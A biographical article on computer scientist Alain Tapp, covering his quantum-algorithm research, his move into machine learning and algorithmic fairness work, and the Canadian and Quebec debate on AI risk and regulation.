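# Alain Tapp: from quantum information to the Quebec debate on AI risk and regulation

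## Research and teaching: from quantum information to machine learning

Alain Tapp, born in Montreal in 1969, is a Canadian computer scientist and a full professor at Université de Montréal. He became known for his work in quantum information, the study of how to store, send and process information using the laws of quantum physics. In the 2010s he moved to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules.

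Tapp lists three degrees on his web page, all from Université de Montréal: a bachelor's in mathematics and computer science (1993), a master's in cryptology, the science of secure communication (1995), and a doctorate in quantum information processing (1999). Gilles Brassard, one of the inventors of quantum cryptography, supervised the master's with Claude Crépeau and the doctorate with Pierre McKenzie. Tapp joined the university's faculty in 2001 and became a full professor in 2012. From July 2010 to June 2012, he directed the Institut transdisciplinaire d'information quantique, a quantum research institute.

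### Amplitude amplification

Many computing problems amount to guessing and checking. A procedure produces a candidate answer, a test checks it, and the procedure runs again if the candidate fails. When each run succeeds with probability a, this takes 1/a runs on average. Brassard, Høyer and colleagues (2000) showed in *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* that a quantum computer needs only a number of runs proportional to 1/√a. Tapp, one of the four authors, was by then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, but had done most of the work in Montreal.

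The speedup comes from the way quantum machines handle probability. A quantum computer can hold many candidates at once, each with a number attached called its amplitude. Measuring the machine produces one candidate, with a probability equal to the square of the size of its amplitude. A success probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore corresponds to an amplitude of 1 in 100. Each ordinary trial adds roughly 1/10,000 to the overall probability of success, while each round of amplification adds roughly 1/100 to the amplitude, so amplification reaches a high probability of success in far fewer steps.

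In one round, the machine flips the sign of the amplitude of every good candidate, which on its own changes no probability. It then runs the guessing procedure backwards, flips the sign of the starting state, and runs the procedure forwards again. The effect is easiest to see as geometry. Picture the machine's state as an arrow in a plane, with "all bad" along the horizontal axis and "all good" along the vertical. The arrow starts at a small angle θ above the horizontal, where sin²θ = a, and each round turns it upwards by 2θ. After m rounds, a measurement gives a good answer with probability

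sin²((2m + 1)θ).

The best choice of m is π/(4θ), rounded down, which leaves the arrow nearly upright and makes the probability of success at least 1 − a.

If a = 1/10,000, then θ is about 0.01 and π/4θ is about 78.5, so the right number of rounds is 78. Each round uses the procedure once in each direction, so with the initial run the total is 157 runs, compared with an average of 10,000 for repeated trials. The chance of success is guaranteed to be at least 99.99%. It rises slowly at first: it is 0.09% after one round, 4.3% after ten and about one half after 39. After 78 rounds it falls again, because further rounds push the arrow past the vertical, and by 157 rounds it is slightly below the original 1 in 10,000.

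This is awkward if nobody knows a in advance. Brassard and his co-authors get around it by picking the number of rounds at random from a range, measuring, and widening the range each time the answer turns out bad. Once the range is wide enough, each attempt succeeds about half the time, and the expected cost is still proportional to 1/√a. (If there is no good answer at all, the search runs forever.)

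They describe amplitude estimation, a way to measure a itself, as their main result. After M iterations, each of which runs the procedure once forwards and once backwards, the estimate lies within 2π√(a(1 − a))/M + π²/M² of the true value with probability at least 8/π², or about 81%. If a = 1/10,000 and M = 10,000, that margin is about 6% of a. The same number of runs used as ordinary trials, 20,000, would produce two successes on average, far too few for an estimate that good. The same technique lets a quantum computer count approximately how many items in a large collection have some property.

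Tapp and his colleagues built on Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm, which handled the special case of one good item in an unsorted collection, and the 2000 paper credits the general idea of amplification to earlier work by Brassard and Peter Høyer. *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey of applications, places amplitude amplification and estimation among the most widely used building blocks in the field. However, the speedup is measured in runs, not seconds. The 157 runs in the example must follow one another without a measurement, so the machine has to keep its state intact throughout, while ordinary trials can run separately on any number of computers.

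### Finding collisions

An earlier result, from Tapp's time as a doctoral student, applies quantum search to a problem in cryptography. A collision is a pair of different inputs to which a function gives the same output. The security of various protocols depends on nobody being able to find a collision in a hash function, which condenses data into a short string. The mathematician Eric Rains had asked, in a talk at AT&T, whether a quantum computer could be better at finding collisions than an ordinary one. Brassard, Høyer and Tapp (1997), in *Quantum Algorithm for the Collision Problem*, answered that it could.

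They assume a function with N possible inputs in which every output comes from exactly two of them, and they count how many times an algorithm has to evaluate the function. The best non-quantum method evaluates random inputs until two give the same output. After about 1.18√N evaluations, the odds of a match are even, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday.

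The quantum method first evaluates k inputs and stores the results in a sorted table. If the table happens to contain a collision, the job is done. If not, each of the k inputs has exactly one partner somewhere outside the table, and a quantum search looks for any of these partners. Since there are k good answers among N inputs, the search takes on the order of √(N/k) evaluations, using a version of Grover's algorithm for several solutions that Tapp had helped to develop in 1996. The total cost is on the order of

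k + √(N/k).

A larger table shortens the search but takes more work to build. The total work is lowest when the table has k = ∛N entries, and it is then also proportional to ∛N.

With a million inputs, the table holds 100 entries. Their 100 partners make up 1 in 10,000 of all inputs, the same odds as in the amplification example, so the search takes about 78 rounds. Filling the table and searching take roughly 180 evaluations in total, while the ordinary method needs about 1,180 for an even chance of success. A table with a single entry would need a search of about 785 rounds, while a table of 10,000 entries would cut the search to about eight but take 10,000 evaluations to fill.

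The practical threat to hash functions is smaller than the cube root suggests. For a hash function with 256-bit outputs, the method reduces the number of evaluations from about 2^128 to about 2^85, but it also needs a table of about 2^85 entries, stored in memory that the quantum computer can read in superposition. Brassard and colleagues conceded that such memory was "a rather scarce resource", though they thought a read-only version might be easier to build.

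Others have made the point about hardware much more forcefully. According to *How significant are the known collision and element distinctness quantum algorithms?*, the gain over plain quantum search is exactly what parallel processors would give. In the example, 100 processors that each search 10,000 inputs would also finish in about 100 steps. This seems a fair objection if the concern is elapsed time and the size of the machine. It has less force if the aim is to limit evaluations, since 100 processors taking 100 steps each perform 10,000 of them. The method can also be improved only so far. Scott Aaronson proved in his thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, that every quantum algorithm for the problem needs at least on the order of N^(1/5) evaluations. That rules out the kind of exponential speedup that Peter Shor's quantum algorithm achieved for factoring.

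### The move to machine learning

Tapp left the quantum institute in 2013. In a technical report the following year, *A new approach in machine learning*, Tapp (2014) mentions his "big move to machine learning" and thanks Yoshua Bengio and his group for accepting him as an intern during a six-month sabbatical. He had been a full professor for two years. He gives no reason for the move in the report, but says he was surprised on arrival that machine learning made so little use of Boolean circuits, which combine bits through simple logical operations such as AND and OR. He notes that these circuits are behind many of the deepest results in his old fields.

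Bengio's group was a leading centre for deep learning, which trains neural networks by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple numerical units. Deep learning is the basis of generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or other content after training on large collections of examples. The group grew into Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal. Mila says Bengio founded it in 1993, and it has been a partnership between universities since 2017. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, Mila has more than 1,500 affiliated researchers, and Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's, has succeeded him as scientific director.

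In his report, Tapp proposes doing without the numerical units. His classifier, a program that sorts data into two categories, is a tree of logic gates. Each gate takes a few bits as input and looks up its one-bit output in a small table, and the top gate's output is the predicted category. Training fills in the tables from the bottom of the tree up. In the simplest version, for each pattern of bits that can reach a gate, the program counts how many training examples with that pattern belong to each category and sets the output to the more common one. For the lower gates, Tapp found it better to choose the output that preserves the most information about the category. In a second stage, the program repeatedly changes one of the tree's inputs at random and keeps the change if the classifier improves.

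The method's appeal is its speed, since a computer can apply a logical operation to 64 examples at once. Tapp's standard tree had 21,845 gates, and training it on 50,000 examples took about ten seconds on an ordinary processor, or 2.5 seconds using all six cores. He reported that the method did significantly better than neural networks with one hidden layer, and that in some contexts it beat deep ones. Some of these claims call for caution, because the published results he used for comparison dated from 2007, which was old for this field, and he described the text as a draft meant to attract feedback. In the report, Tapp applied his tools as a theorist to a new subject, though generative AI later developed from neural networks.

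By 2019 he was working on fairness with a group around Ulrich Aïvodji and Sébastien Gambs at Université du Québec à Montréal. When decisions about loans or jobs are automated, deleting a sensitive attribute such as ethnic origin from someone's file does not prevent discrimination, because other entries, like the person's neighbourhood, may reveal it. The group's paper *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing* (Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues, 2019) presents GANSan, a system that alters those other entries too.

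GANSan trains two programs against each other. The sanitizer rewrites a profile, and the discriminator tries to predict the hidden attribute from the rewritten version. Training penalizes the sanitizer when the discriminator predicts better than chance and for every change the sanitizer makes to the profile, and the user sets the weight of each penalty. If 90% of people belong to one group, a program that always names that group is right 90% of the time without using the profile. GANSan therefore averages the discriminator's error rates for the two groups, so a score of one half means the discriminator is doing no better than chance.

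The rewritten profile has the same form as the original, so people could in principle run the sanitizer on their own device before applying for a job, and the employer would never see the original. In the paper's tests on real data, the method was effective, with a trade-off between fairness and the usefulness of the data. It seems to have an inherent weakness, because the sanitizer learns to defeat the discriminator it trained with, and a better discriminator might still recover the attribute.

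The other paper, *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), showed that a company could make an unfair model look fair by presenting an explanation that still matches most of the model's decisions. The paper presented this as a warning. European data protection rules require explanations for some automated decisions but do not specify what makes an explanation valid, which the paper called a loophole that dishonest companies could use. In making that criticism, Tapp and his five co-authors took a position on regulation, though a narrow one.

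His page lists the ethics of algorithms among his research interests, along with the philosophy of science, natural language processing and deep learning. The two 2019 papers clearly belong to the ethics of algorithms, since they deal with discrimination by systems already in use. Catastrophic risk, the risk of harm to very large numbers of people, is a separate issue, and a researcher who cares a great deal about discrimination could hold any view on it.

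Mitacs, a Canadian non-profit that pairs university researchers with companies, lists Tapp on a project with the software firm ServiceNow Canada. The project aimed to learn models of cause and effect from less data than usual by using causal relationships that scientists already know. This would help in medicine, where experiments can be costly or invasive. The listing includes no results. In 2018, Tapp also became an associate member of RALI, the university's laboratory for applied computational linguistics. His page lists him as an associate member of Mila since 2016, but Mila's directory entry, *Alain Tapp*, had him under "Alumni" in late 2026, so that membership has probably ended.

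### Teaching and public lectures

Outside Montreal, Tapp has worked with the University of Havana since 2014, and he travels there regularly to give intensive courses and lectures.

At least one of his lectures on AI was for a general audience. TimeWorld's *Dossier de presse* (2022), the press kit for a three-day AI congress at Université de Montréal in May 2022, lists him as a speaker, with a talk entitled "Experts, robots et formules, qui devrions nous écouter ?" (experts, robots and formulas: whom should we listen to?). Each speaker had 30 minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion with the audience. The organisers asked every speaker to put the title as a question, so the title is little indication of how Tapp answered it. The congress took place six months before ChatGPT came out and ten months before the open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models.

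## Public statements on AI risk and regulation since 2023

Searches under Tapp's name turned up no interview, article or quotation in which he discusses AI risk or regulation. The searches were not exhaustive, so he may have spoken on the subject, signed one of the open letters described below or taken part in Quebec's consultation on AI. His web page lists no media appearances and has no commentary on these questions. Université du Québec en Outaouais's list of press coverage of ChatGPT, *IA réactions et inquiétudes*, has no entry under his name, but it gives only authors and headlines, so it would not show an article that quoted him.

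### The open letters

Mila and IVADO, two organisations to which Tapp belonged, took a position early. On 29 March 2023, Mila (2023) announced that Yoshua Bengio and several hundred others had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They argued that AI able to rival human intelligence could pose serious risks to society and humanity, and that laboratories should use the time to make their systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Two days later, IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, backed the pause in a short notice, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and said that several of its leaders had signed the letter.

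Tapp says he has been a member of IVADO since its creation, but belonging to Mila and IVADO is not evidence of what he thought of the letter. Mila named Bengio and six other signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as examples from a much longer list. IVADO named nobody. It was referring to its leadership, and Tapp describes himself only as a member.

Even a signature would settle only part of the question. Someone can think ChatGPT is unreliable and still fear its successors, or take the danger seriously and doubt that a six-month pause would make much difference. The leading laboratories did not pause development.

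In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular measure, so supporters and opponents of the pause could both sign it. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went much further than its pause letter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support.

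### Canada's failed AI act

In Canada, the debate over government action centred on the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, which the federal government introduced in June 2022. By April 2023, a second open letter was asking Ottawa to speed up AI legislation through the bill, according to the description of the podcast episode *(Détours) Robots vs Humanité* (2023), which is about the two letters.

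AIDA would have required the companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and of biased output, which roughly means unjustified discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin. *Transformation de la réglementation à l'ère de l'IA* (2023), from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, grouped AIDA with the European Union's AI Act as a law that sorts systems by level of risk. CIFAR saw this as a continuation of methods regulators had developed for product safety.

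The approach works best when a product's purpose is clear in advance. A program that ranks job applicants is fairly easy to classify, but ChatGPT is harder because one person may use it to write a cover letter and another to sort applicants' letters. The government proposed amendments in late 2023 to cover such general-purpose systems.

Civil-society groups raised more basic objections in 2023 and 2024. They said the government had drafted AIDA without proper public consultation and had left too much of its content to later regulations. They also objected that the minister in charge of promoting the industry would also enforce the rules. Some asked the government to remove AIDA from Bill C-27, which died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

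### The law in Canada and Quebec

In April 2023, the Quebec government asked its innovation council, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, to lead a non-partisan discussion on regulating AI. The council brought together nearly 250 experts under Luc Sirois, the province's chief innovator. It submitted its report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024), to the economy ministry in January 2024. Its recommendations included a framework law for AI.

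By March 2026, nothing comparable had replaced AIDA at the federal level. In *Trouver le juste équilibre*, an analysis from the law firm Osler, Fekete, Hodgett and colleagues (2026) wrote that Canada still had no overall framework for AI and relied on sector-specific laws and laws of general application. A witness warned the House of Commons ethics committee against dealing with each effect of AI only as it appeared (Chambre des communes, 2026). The witness wanted Canada to look at where the technology was heading and start preparing, but acknowledged that the organisations leading its development were mostly abroad. That limits what Canadian law can do about catastrophic risk, because the federal government can regulate the systems that companies sell and use in Canada but cannot by itself stop a laboratory in California from training a more powerful one.

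Since September 2023, Quebec's privacy law has required a business to tell people when it uses their personal information to make a decision about them entirely by automated means. If they ask, the business must also give the reasons for the decision and the main factors behind it.

Tapp's 2019 work on fairwashing suggests a weakness in this kind of rule. According to the abstract in Mila's directory, the paper's program, LaundryML, searches for lists of simple rules that can serve as misleading explanations, either of a whole system or of individual decisions, which are what the Quebec law covers. Someone refused a loan sees only the explanation for that refusal and cannot compare it with the decisions on other applicants.

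The argument depends on the assumption that whoever checks the explanation has little other evidence. A regulator with access to the system could run test cases through it and compare the results for different groups, which would make the deception much harder. If so, the right to an explanation is a weak protection on its own, and how well people are protected depends largely on whether regulators have the access and staff to run such tests.
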